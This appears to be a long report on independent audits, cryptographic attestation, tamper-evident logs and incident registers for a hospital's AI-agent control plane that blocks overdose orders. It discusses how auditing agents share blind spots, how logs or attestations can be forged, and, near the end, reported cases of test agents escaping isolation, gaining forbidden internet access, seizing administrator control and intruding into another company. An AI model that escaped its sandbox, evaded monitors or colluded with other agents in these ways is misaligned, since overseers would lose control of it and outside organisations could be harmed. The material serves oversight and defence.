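Most of the evidence described so far comes from the people who built the gate or who want to use it. The supplier wrote the specification, proved that the program meets it and chose many of the test orders. In an audit, somebody else examines a stated claim and the evidence for it. Auditors repeat some of the supplier's checks and also independently interpret what the gate is supposed to do.

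For example, the gate limits the total dose over a twelve-hour period. Suppose its engineers take this to mean midnight to noon and noon to midnight, and write both the program and the tests that way. An 80 kg patient could then get 60 mg at 11:30 p.m. and another 60 mg an hour later, and every test would still pass. An auditor working from the hospital's written rule might take "period" to mean any twelve hours, and would then try those two orders.

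### How safety standards grade independence

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires independence for some of its objectives. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from a maker of testing tools, says this is meant to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. The check must be done by a different person or a suitable tool, but that person can work for the same company and even report to the same manager. Programmers are not allowed to write the tests for the detailed requirements behind their own code, though they may write those for the higher-level requirements. For data files such as the hospital's dose table, one person creates the file, a second verifies it and a third confirms that the second did it properly.

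Level B is the closest match for the hospital's gate. Rapita Systems counts 69 objectives at that level, 21 of which need independence, compared with 33 of 71 at Level A. Other published counts of the objectives that need independence are three lower at every level, so the hospital should take the list from the standard itself.

IEC 61508 adds a separate review, the functional safety assessment, and grades the assessor's independence by SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives the minimum for each level:

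| SIL | Minimum assessor | Preferred assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | |

The hospital chose SIL 3 for its gate, so it should look for an outside organisation. Omron cites a note in the standard that lets an in-house body count as one if its management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small supplier may need an outsider even to provide an "independent person". ABB warns that IEC 61511, the process-industry version, is less strict and does not base the required independence on the SIL. A supplier that promises an assessment "to the IEC standards" should therefore say which one.

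These assessments are usually short. According to Lundteigen's university text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, one or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site. They spot-check the main documents, interview staff, and ask whether the methods were appropriate and whether anybody overlooked anything. One item on the sample checklist is whether the system's outputs stay in a safe state until somebody resets it. Assessors could find that nobody had considered a restart of the hospital's gate, but they would probably not discover an unknown route to the pharmacy in two days of interviews.

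### When the auditor is also an AI

These grades concern people and organisations, but an audit of AI agents may also use AI agents, for example to read millions of log entries. An auditing agent can share the blind spots of the agent it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. One covers who controls the auditor, and another covers the technical components that the auditor and the audited agent share, which the paper calls the substrate.

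| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two sides share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and the auditor has its own route to the data |

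The last scale covers evidence, from the agent's own account of what it did to records that the audited side could not have forged. The audit's grade is the lowest of the three grades, because an attacker who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weakness. An audit therefore gets 0 if a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the audited company's own model on the agent's own reports.

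A person who repeats a check shares none of these components with an AI agent. A short hand-written program doesn't share the model either, but it may share the data. If the auditors' program reads patients' weights through the same connection as the gate, it will repeat any error that connection introduces. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding the same number of independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. By the same arithmetic, three such judges would be worth about 1.6 independent votes.

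### Where the figure of 5.9 per cent comes from

To compare audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander model an agent that matches invoices to orders and flags discrepancies. In their version of a conventional internal audit, the company's own team runs a second agent from the same model family over the provider's logs. They calculate the chance that this audit finds and reports a fault the first agent missed.

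The result depends on figures that the researchers assumed rather than measured. They assumed that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of those misses come from causes that make both agents miss the fault, and that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what its agent catches. Of 100 faults that the first agent misses, the second therefore also misses 90. It catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten, and the internal team reports about 5.9 of the 100 faults.

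This covers only the two kinds of fault that the second agent could see: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The audit finds no faults of the other two kinds, in which an operator rewrites the log or the two agents secretly coordinate, because under the model's assumptions the provider's logs would show no trace of either.

The 5.9 per cent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent as the shared misses vary from 95 to 80 per cent and the reporting rate from 40 to 80 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for a real system. The model also assumes that the human auditors can't find faults themselves, so the figure doesn't describe a team that opens invoices and phones suppliers. The comparison with other arrangements is more useful.

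| Who audits, and how | Grade | Hidden instruction | Worst of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and fixed rules, strongest evidence | 1 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, otherwise as in the previous row | 2 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
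| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different models and fixed rules, provider's logs | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |

In this model, a company gains far more from changing the auditor's technology than from hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family. That conclusion also depends on the assumed reporting rates, 60 per cent for internal teams and 90 per cent for outside firms. If managers suppressed so many findings that an internal team reported only one in ten, the third row would fall to 8.6 per cent, slightly below the figure for the outside firm with the shared model.

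The overall grade can mislead too. An audit with grade 2 on every scale finds 45.8 per cent of faults in the worst case, fewer than the grade 1 internal team in the table. The hospital should therefore ask its auditor for all three grades. These grades describe only the auditor's independence and the integrity of the evidence, and a highly independent auditor can still examine the wrong claim.

### A plan for the hospital

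The hospital and the auditor first agree on a claim that the auditor could find to be false. "The control plane keeps patients safe" is too vague to audit. A claim for the first three months of the year might read: "The gate released no agent's order that took a patient's total dose above the configured ceiling for the recorded weight, and no agent's order reached the pharmacy by another route." The claim should also specify the wards, the version of the gate and the definition of a period.

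They also agree on how strong a conclusion the hospital is paying for. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, auditors mostly ask questions and compare figures, then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all important respects, though this is still no guarantee. The hospital needs reasonable assurance for this claim, because an auditor who interviewed the engineers and read their summaries could honestly give limited assurance while two unexplained orders reached the pharmacy every night. For the learned monitor, the hospital can ask the auditor to carry out agreed tests and report the results without an overall conclusion.

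The supplier's contract must include the auditors' right of access before anybody needs it. The auditors need the gate's source code, the settings in use on the wards, the pharmacy's own log, and a list of every account that can change an order. They should take the log directly from the pharmacy system, because the supplier's dashboard might omit the orders they are looking for. They also need to know which model the monitor uses. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rules, withholding this limits the grade for shared components to 1. The auditors should also check which rules the gate has loaded, since the same paper mentions a guardrail package that silently left out most of its rules.

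Sampling is unsuitable for some of the work. In the earlier example, nobody could explain two of the 5,000 changes made in one night. A random sample of 60 changes would have about a 2.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditors should therefore compare the complete logs. At 50,000 orders a day, the three months contain 4.5 million orders from agents, which a program can handle easily.

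Samples are more useful where people have to do the checking. The auditors could reweigh 300 patients chosen at random and compare the results with the recorded weights. If they find no serious errors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of recorded weights are seriously wrong. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients. They should draw a separate sample of emergency admissions at night, when staff are more likely to guess a weight.

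The auditors write their own short program from the hospital's dose rule, without looking at the gate's code, and use it to recalculate the total for all 4.5 million orders. Any disagreement with the gate has to be explained, including cases where the gate was right and the auditors had misread the rule. They also rerun the supplier's proofs and confirm that none was skipped. They attend the doctors' hidden-overdose test in person because a written summary might leave out that a colleague had warned the doctor.

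Security testers on the audit team look for routes around the gate. They repeat the hospital's own connection tests, then try a maintenance password, a doctor's open browser session and a nurse's note worded like an order. With the hospital's permission, they then place one order for a fictitious patient directly in the pharmacy system and check whether the nightly log comparison reports it. If it doesn't, three months of clean comparisons are very little evidence that no orders bypassed the gate.

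The report should state what the auditors examined and what they left out. Even a genuine record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the download had stopped at exactly the program's size limit. If the auditors expect 4.5 million orders in the hospital's log export and find exactly one million, they should suspect a similar limit. A named person with the authority to refuse must sign the conclusion, even if AI systems did much of the reading.

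A reasonable conclusion would cover both parts of the claim and say that the auditors did not assess whether 1 mg per kg is the right ceiling or whether the monitor recognises a wrong diagnosis. The hospital then gives each finding an owner and a date. Yokogawa points out that the user of a safety system keeps final responsibility even after delegating the work, so the hospital can't pass that responsibility to its auditor.

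The IEC standards require an assessment before a system starts operating. Lundteigen recommends one or two earlier ones, because design errors cost more to correct later. Lundteigen also describes further mandatory assessments at regular intervals, for example every five years. Five years is too long for a control plane whose agents get a new model every month. The hospital should have one audit during design, one before the agents place real orders and one every year after that. It should also repeat the relevant parts of the audit after any change to the gate, the routes to the pharmacy or the kinds of order that agents may place.

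### Who has to audit now

None of the new AI audit laws and commitments in the United States requires this audit, because they deal mainly with the companies that develop large models.

Illinois has gone furthest. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit duty applies to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. From 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, they must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls for compliance. The law may cover the company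 whose model the hospital's agents use, but the auditor would have no reason to visit the hospital or test its gate.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require independent audits. Two Californian proposals from 2025 could each affect a vendor of control planes. SB 813 would let approved private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state. A hospital in California should check whether either has become law before it chooses an auditor.

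The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and doesn't create a public authority with mandatory access or penalties. Vellante (2026) reports in *The AI control gap*, a trade-press analysis, that the accord includes external assessment, as well as oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Anthropic also committed in September to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could learn a lot about the model behind the hospital's agents, but not whether an agent on a particular ward can bypass the gate.

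ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify an organisation's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. It could be relevant if the hospital or its supplier wants a certificate. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it covers the certifier's impartiality but not shared technology or the strength of the evidence. The hospital can use it to check the body that issued a supplier's certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover the gate.

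European law comes closest to covering the control plane itself, because from August 2028 the AI Act may require an outside body to assess the learned monitor as part of a medical device. The hospital has to arrange everything else in its plan through contracts.

### Payment, people and criteria

An auditor paid by the hospital has a reason not to upset it. Most outside audits of algorithms work this way, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say that auditors with the highest grade of independence from the audited party barely exist. The hospital could ask its liability insurer to appoint and pay the auditor, since the insurer would lose money if the gate let overdoses through. Failing that, it can fix the fee in advance, let the auditor report directly to the board and promise to publish the result. A private contract could also copy the Illinois law's rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest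 and publication. The auditor also needs to understand the system well enough to question it. The FAA was financially independent of Boeing but knew too little about the 737 MAX to challenge Boeing's proposals.

Finding someone with the right knowledge may therefore be harder than finding someone independent. Few people understand all three of functional safety, AI agents and hospital prescribing, but the hospital can hire a small team. A functional safety assessor can examine the gate, a security tester can look for other routes, and a pharmacist from another hospital can judge the rules. Companies already sell functional safety assessments, but some of them, including Yokogawa, also make safety systems, so the hospital should ask what else the assessor sells. Using AI agents to make up for a shortage of people brings back the problem of shared blind spots. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander,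 Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

The auditor can judge the gate against the written claim, the dose rule and the SIL 3 requirements of IEC 61508, but no accepted standard sets how good a learned monitor must be or how many overdoses an approving doctor should catch. The hospital can supply its own criteria from the target it set earlier. For example, it could require the monitor to miss no more than one harmful order in ten and to hold no more orders than pharmacists have time to read. The auditor can then report whether the monitor met those criteria on a described set of orders, but should refuse to call it "adequate" if the hospital hasn't defined what that means.

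## What attestations and logs can show

Auditors visit the hospital only occasionally. Between visits, it learns what its gate is doing from records such as a letter from the supplier, an accountant's report, a signed message from a server and millions of log entries. An attestation is a statement about a system that a third party can check or hold someone to. Attestations include management statements, in which the organisation's own executives vouch for the system, and auditors' reports, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on it. They also include cryptographic proofs, which a computer's hardware produces to identify the software that ran there.

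### Management statements and auditors' reports

Suppose the chief executive of the gate's supplier signs a letter saying, "Our gate blocks every order above the configured ceiling." The letter contains no evidence about the gate, but if the statement is false and the hospital relied on it, the hospital may have a claim against the supplier, depending on the contract and local law. The hospital should put the statement in the contract, with the version of the gate and the consequences if the statement is false. A vague statement such as "We take patient safety seriously" creates almost no liability, because nobody could show that it was false.

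The best-known auditor's report on a technology supplier is SOC 2, which follows professional standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains a description of the system, a statement by management that the description is fair and the controls suitable, and an accountant's opinion on the same points. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

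AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. Suppose the supplier requires a second engineer to approve every change to the gate. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether this control is suitable. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also check 25 changes for the second engineer's approval. The control would still pass if both engineers approved a ceiling of 10 mg per kg instead of 1 mg per kg.

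A Type 2 report can cover a short period. The report of ATPI (2025), a travel company, covers its booking system from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025. A report on the hospital's supplier for the same period would not cover a version of the gate released in March. ATPI's report describes controls meant to give "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. The hospital should check what its supplier has committed to, because an auditor may have no reason to examine the dose rule if the supplier never promised to enforce it.

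The hospital also has to check that the audit was real. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* (May 2026) describes a whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a compliance start-up, produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this account. The article also relays a warning that organisations that relied on a flawed report may be liable for it. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page says the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The hospital can ask whether the auditor is licensed and takes part in peer review, whether the report covers the gate, and what has changed since the audit period ended.

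Lawyers writing for Data Protection Report say they "might agree" with a vendor's claim that SOC 2 is insufficient for evaluating AI controls. They also want fixed limits in code. The hospital's gate has such limits, but even a good SOC 2 report can't show which version of the gate checked a particular order.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A cryptographic proof can show this. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that keeps the program inside it separate from the rest of the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure called remote attestation, because the person checking doesn't need access to the machine. For the hospital's gate, it would work like this:

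1. The server loads the gate into the TEE, which computes a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash. The hash of the program is called its measurement.
2. An agent submits an order and the gate decides. The gate then computes a second hash from the order and the verdict.
3. The TEE puts both hashes into a document and signs it with a key that the hardware platform protects. The supplier can't use this key to sign a document of its own.
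4. The hospital checks the signature using a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider.
5. The hospital compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved version, and recomputes the second hash from the order and verdict it received.

If everything matches, the hospital knows that this exact program gave this verdict on this order. The hospital should also include a new random number in each request. Otherwise, a compromised server could reuse an earlier attestation document when an agent repeats an order.

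Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing a line of the protected program in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the program's answer in another 100. The checks detected every change. Running inside the TEE slowed the system by 34 per cent on average. Each document took about a tenth of a second to produce, which is acceptable for a gate that handles 35 orders a minute.

The auditors should compile the source code they examined and compute the expected value in step 5 from the result. This works only if compiling the same code always produces an identical program. If the supplier provides the value instead, a match shows only that the supplier's chosen program ran.

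If the gate loads the dose table after step 1, somebody could also change the ceiling from 1 mg to 10 mg per kg without changing the measurement. The gate should include a hash of the current table in each signed document. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar point about the guardrail package that left out most of its rules. Attesting the package alone would not have revealed the omission.

A proof that a program ran also doesn't show that it works well. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content. The model ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the program that called the service but not the model itself. The same would be true of the hospital's learned monitor if it called a supplier's model over the internet. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

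*AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a method for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output. This could help with the outside service, but the output could still be wrong. *AI Identity* also points out that a trusted execution environment (TEE) faithfully runs whatever code it is given.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour as well. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job. At the hospital, this might reveal that an agent assigned to renew insulin on one ward is reading files from another. But somebody would still have to set the right limits for that job.

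### When somebody can open the server

In 2025, university researchers showed that physical access to a server can defeat hardware attestation. They placed inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory, extracted secret keys and used them to forge attestations. The chip makers Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

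This matters most if the supplier runs the gate in its own building, because the hospital would then be checking the supplier's claims with hardware that the supplier's technicians can open. A cloud provider with no stake in the gate is a better host, although the hospital then has to trust the provider's staff and its signing keys. Either way, the proof depends partly on locked doors, staff checks and records of who entered the server room. The signed document does not cover these safeguards, but an auditor can examine them.

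### Logs that reveal changes

Remote attestation covers one verdict at a time. To show what the gate did over three months, the hospital needs a log that nobody can change unnoticed. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) links the records in a chain. Each record holds the agent's proposal and reasons, the verdict, the action taken, a hash of the facts used and a hash of the previous record.

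Suppose an engineer wants to hide an overdose and changes record 500 from 120 mg to 60 mg. The hash of record 500 no longer matches the one stored in record 501. The engineer can update the hash in record 501, but then record 501 no longer matches the hash stored in record 502, and so on to the end of the log. A person with full control of the log can recalculate all these hashes in seconds, and every hash in the altered chain will then match.

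The hospital therefore needs a witness it doesn't control, such as its insurer. A program combines the hashes of all the records in pairs, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, called the root, is left. The hospital sends each new root to the insurer. If the engineer later changes record 500, the root computed from the log will no longer match the one the insurer holds.

An auditor can check one order without the whole log. If a day's log has 50,000 records, 16 hashes are enough to show that a given record belongs under the root. A similar proof shows that a later root extends an earlier one without changing old records. The certificate authorities that web browsers rely on have used this kind of log, called Certificate Transparency, for years.

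The witness can't protect records added since the last root it received. If the hospital sends a root every ten minutes, somebody could still change the latest 350 or so records. A false record also gets a valid hash, and an order that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain. Finding such orders still requires the comparison with the pharmacy's own log.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered or invented it without being detected. Each grade exposes every kind of tampering that the previous grade does, plus one more.

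| Grade | Evidence at the hospital | Additional tampering it reveals | Who could still deceive the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent's own summary of its orders | None | The agent |
| 1 | The supplier's ordinary log | Changes by the agent | An operator or the supplier |
| 2 | Signed records under a root held by an outsider | Later changes by an operator or the supplier | A supplier that writes false records from the start |
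| 3 | Records produced and signed inside an attested TEE | Records invented outside the attested program | Somebody who has broken the TEE or stolen its keys |

For grade 3, the auditor checks the attestation against the expected measurement and confirms that the records' signing key belongs to the attested program. The auditor then checks each record's signature and its place under a witnessed root. The evidence as a whole has the grade of the weakest record the conclusion needs. For example, if the gate's verdicts are grade 3 but the patients' weights come from an ordinary database log, which is grade 1, a conclusion that needs both is grade 1.

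A hospital that trusts its supplier not to invent records can reasonably start with grade 2 evidence. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of four faults, moving from grade 2 to grade 3 made no difference, because none of the faults involved inventing records from the start. When they added such a fault, every audit with evidence below grade 3 had a worst-case detection rate of zero. The law may require less than grade 2, since Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but doesn't require logs that reveal tampering.

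Better evidence also reduces patients' privacy, because it requires keeping more records for longer. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest applying these protections only to the records that conclusions depend on. To support its claim about the ceiling, the hospital needs the dose, weight and verdict, but not the agent's full reading of a patient's psychiatric history.

### Integrity is not coverage

Even grade 3 evidence can cover only part of what happened. Certisyn, which sells verification services, had web downloads that stopped at a size limit. A TEE can sign a correct hash of such a download, but the hash is evidence only about the first part of the page.

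Likewise, if the connection cuts off a long patient record before the last page, where the allergy is listed, the gate could produce a genuine log entry showing that it found no allergy.

Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between two visits. In 294 of them, the size in bytes hadn't changed, so a check of file size alone would have missed nearly 99 per cent of the changes. Changing a dose from 60 mg to 80 mg doesn't change the size of the record either. These figures come from one company's measurements of its own records, so they don't show how common such gaps are elsewhere.

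Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include its scope, separately from its grade. The scope covers whether the reading finished, what it was taken from, and what was left out and why. For the hospital's three-month log, the entry might be: "Export complete. All agents' orders on wards 1 to 30, January to March. Excludes 212 orders that staff entered by hand during the outage on 9 February." Without a stated scope, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. The auditor should still compare a stated scope with the pharmacy's log, since whoever wrote the scope may not know about a missing ward.

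### A certificate for each permitted action

A log can record that the gate released an order but not which facts and approvals the gate relied on. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes attaching a signed certificate to every permitted action. The certificate records the exact action, a hash of the evidence, the version of the rules, and any approvals from people or automated reviewers. It also states when it expires and which identity may carry out the action.

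The system applies stricter checks to more serious actions. It scores each proposal on factors including how much it could affect, how hard it would be to undo and how uncertain the evidence is. It can allow a minor action using fixed rules alone, but a serious one also needs several reviewers and a person's signature.

Only a separate program, the broker, can carry out the action. Just before doing so, it checks the certificate's signature, its expiry time, the rules in force and whether the facts have changed. Suppose a doctor approves 80 mg for a patient whose recorded weight is 80 kg, and a nurse then corrects the weight to 58 kg. The broker would find the change and refuse the order. If the duty pharmacist used the stop switch, the control plane could cancel all certificates that agents hadn't yet used.

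The broker refuses all serious actions if it can't check whether the certificates for them have been revoked. At the hospital, a broken connection could then delay every insulin order, so this design needs the same manual fallback as the gate. A certificate can also contain false evidence from a genuine source, such as a faulty scale. A doctor's signature on a specific order prevents anyone from reusing the approval for another order, but it doesn't prove that the doctor read what they signed.

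He and Yu tested a prototype on one workstation with simulated target systems. Three engineers had labelled 500 proposed actions in advance, and the prototype ran the set five times, for 2,500 attempts. The broker's checks typically took 0.15 milliseconds. Certificates averaged 3.4 kilobytes, or about 170 megabytes a day for the hospital's 50,000 orders. The prototype chose the same level of checking as the engineers in 96.8 per cent of cases.

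The prototype also had an unsafe admission rate of 0.4 per cent. This can't be read as a probability of failure on demand, because the paper doesn't say how many of the 500 actions were unsafe. If the rate refers to all attempts and a fifth of the actions were unsafe, the prototype let through 1 in 50 of the unsafe actions. The test shows that the design can run quickly on a small scale, but it gives little evidence of how often a hospital's control plane would miss an overdose.

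### Matching claims to evidence

The hospital can use these attestations for the following claims, provided it deals with the remaining doubts in some other way.

| Claim | Attestation that supports it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepts responsibility if the gate releases an order above the ceiling | Management statement in the contract | Whether the gate works, and whether the supplier could pay |
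| A second engineer approved changes to the gate from January to June | Auditor's report: SOC 2 Type 2 for that period | Changes the auditor didn't sample, changes since June, and approved mistakes |
| Version 4.2 of the gate gave this verdict on this order | Cryptographic proof: remote attestation covering the program, dose table, order and verdict | Wrong rules or weights; tampering by somebody with access to the server |
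| Nobody has changed the gate's log since the insurer received the root | Cryptographic proof: signed records under a witnessed root | False or missing records from before then |
| A doctor approved this order on the recorded facts | Cryptographic proof: the certificate for that order | Whether the doctor read it, and whether the facts were right |
| No agent's order reached the pharmacy by another route | Auditor's report on a comparison of complete logs with a stated scope | Orders logged under a doctor's name, and routes that neither log covers |
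| The learned monitor recognises harmful orders | None of these; it needs test results | How well the test orders match those on the wards |

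## Keeping an incident register that counts as evidence

Once the control plane is in service, every harmful order an agent proposes tests it again. A tamper-evident log preserves what happened, but failures don't stand out in it, because a missed overdose is recorded like any other approved order. The hospital therefore needs an incident register that records each failure of a layer in enough detail for later calculations.

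### What an entry holds

Suppose a patient weighs 58 kg, the record lists 80 kg, and an agent orders 80 mg of the blood thinner. The gate, the monitor and the doctor all let the order through. A nurse notices how thin the patient is and calls the pharmacist, who cancels it. The entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Demand | Order for 80 mg; the patient's true ceiling is 58 mg |
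| Gate | Released it, correctly applying the rule to the recorded weight |
| Learned monitor | No alert |
| Doctor | Approved it after six seconds |
| Outcome | Near miss; a nurse noticed before the first dose |
| Dates | Ordered and noticed on 3 March, entered on 4 March |
| Versions | Gate 4.2, dose table 31, monitor 7, agents' model of 1 March |
| Cause | A clerk typed an estimated weight on admission |
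| Correction | Second weighing before high-risk orders; tested on 20 March |
| Exposure | 1.55 million orders and about 155 demands in March |

The hospital has to record the exposure every month, including months without an incident. It can count the orders from the gate's log, but it has to estimate the number of demands from the gate's refusals and the harmful orders that pharmacists find when they review samples.

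The cause may take much longer to find than the other details. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of agents' misbehaviour to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fix addresses the root cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to provide the basic facts. The hospital can likewise open an entry within a day and mark the cause "unknown" until somebody finds it.

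The register also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. If the nurse and the pharmacist both report the 80 mg order, that is one incident. If one change in a laboratory's units leads to 40 harmful orders, the register should have a single entry that lists all 40.

### Why near misses matter

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

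The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names before sharing a report. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

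A doctor who approved an overdose in six seconds has a similar reason to keep quiet. The hospital could ask another hospital's safety team to receive the reports and remove the names. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, a promise the supplier's engineers need too.

Near misses also provide evidence about a single layer before anybody gets hurt. If only the monitor is credited as a second layer, the gate is allowed to miss 1 harmful order in 1,825, or about one a year. Suppose staff catch five orders in a year that the gate's own rules should have stopped. If the gate were within its limit, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 per cent, so the hospital should conclude that the gate is over its limit, even if no patient was harmed. The order for the 58 kg patient counts against the control plane as a whole but not towards the five, because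 the gate applied its rule correctly.

### What the numbers can refute

A count of incidents gives a rate only if the number of runs is also known. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken problematic steps. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Mills adds that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, 1 run in 10 went wrong if there were 300,000 runs, but only 1 in 10,000 if there were 300 million.

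The hospital knows its exposure better, at about 1,825 demands a year, but staff won't report every miss. Suppose they report 60 per cent. The highest miss rate that a year's reports leave possible, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

highest possible miss rate = m / (demands × share of misses reported)

Here m is the average number of reports per year at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of getting this year's number or fewer. It is 3.0 if there were no reports this year and 7.75 if there were three. With no reports, the limit is 3.0 / (1,825 × 0.6), or 0.27 per cent.

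| Reports of misses in the year | Highest possible miss rate | Misses a year at that rate | Chance of at least this many reports if the hospital meets its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 5 | |
| 1 | 0.43% | 8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.57% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.71% | 13 | 0.02% |

The target is a pfd of 0.0055 per cent, so a year without a report rules out only miss rates at least about 50 times the target. The hospital would need about 50 years without a report to support the target.

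Evidence against the claim takes much less time to collect. The last column assumes that staff report every miss, the assumption most favourable to the hospital. Even so, a control plane that meets the target would produce two or more reports in only 1 year in 200. Two confirmed misses with separate causes are therefore enough to reject the claim. A single report is a strong reason to investigate, but it could be bad luck.

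The 60 per cent is also an estimate. Reviewers could read a sample of patients' charts and check how many of the serious medication errors they find are already in the register. If staff had reported 12 of 20, the true share could be from 36 to 81 per cent. If it were 36 per cent, a year without reports would rule out only miss rates above 0.46 per cent. Staff may also report agents' errors less often than each other's, especially if management likes the agents.

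Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. If the control plane misses ten orders a year and the share reported falls from 60 to 30 per cent, reports fall from six to three even though the wards are no safer. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is.

### Five disclosures from 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents in their own tests had reached other organisations' systems. These companies have far more engineers than a hospital does, so their cases are a reasonable test of what a register needs. The dates for Meta and Google come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

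| Company | Layer that failed | Who noticed | From event to company's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation of the test environment; response to earlier alerts | The victim, Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 11 July to 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Isolation, through a misconfiguration; monitoring of test runs | Anthropic, in a later search | April at the earliest to 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | The same | Anthropic, in August | January to September |
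| Meta | Isolation, through a misconfiguration | Not stated | Date of event not stated; disclosed on 5 August |
| Google | Apparently isolation | Not stated | May to 18 September |

OpenAI's case shows most clearly the value of recording near misses. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began on 11 July.

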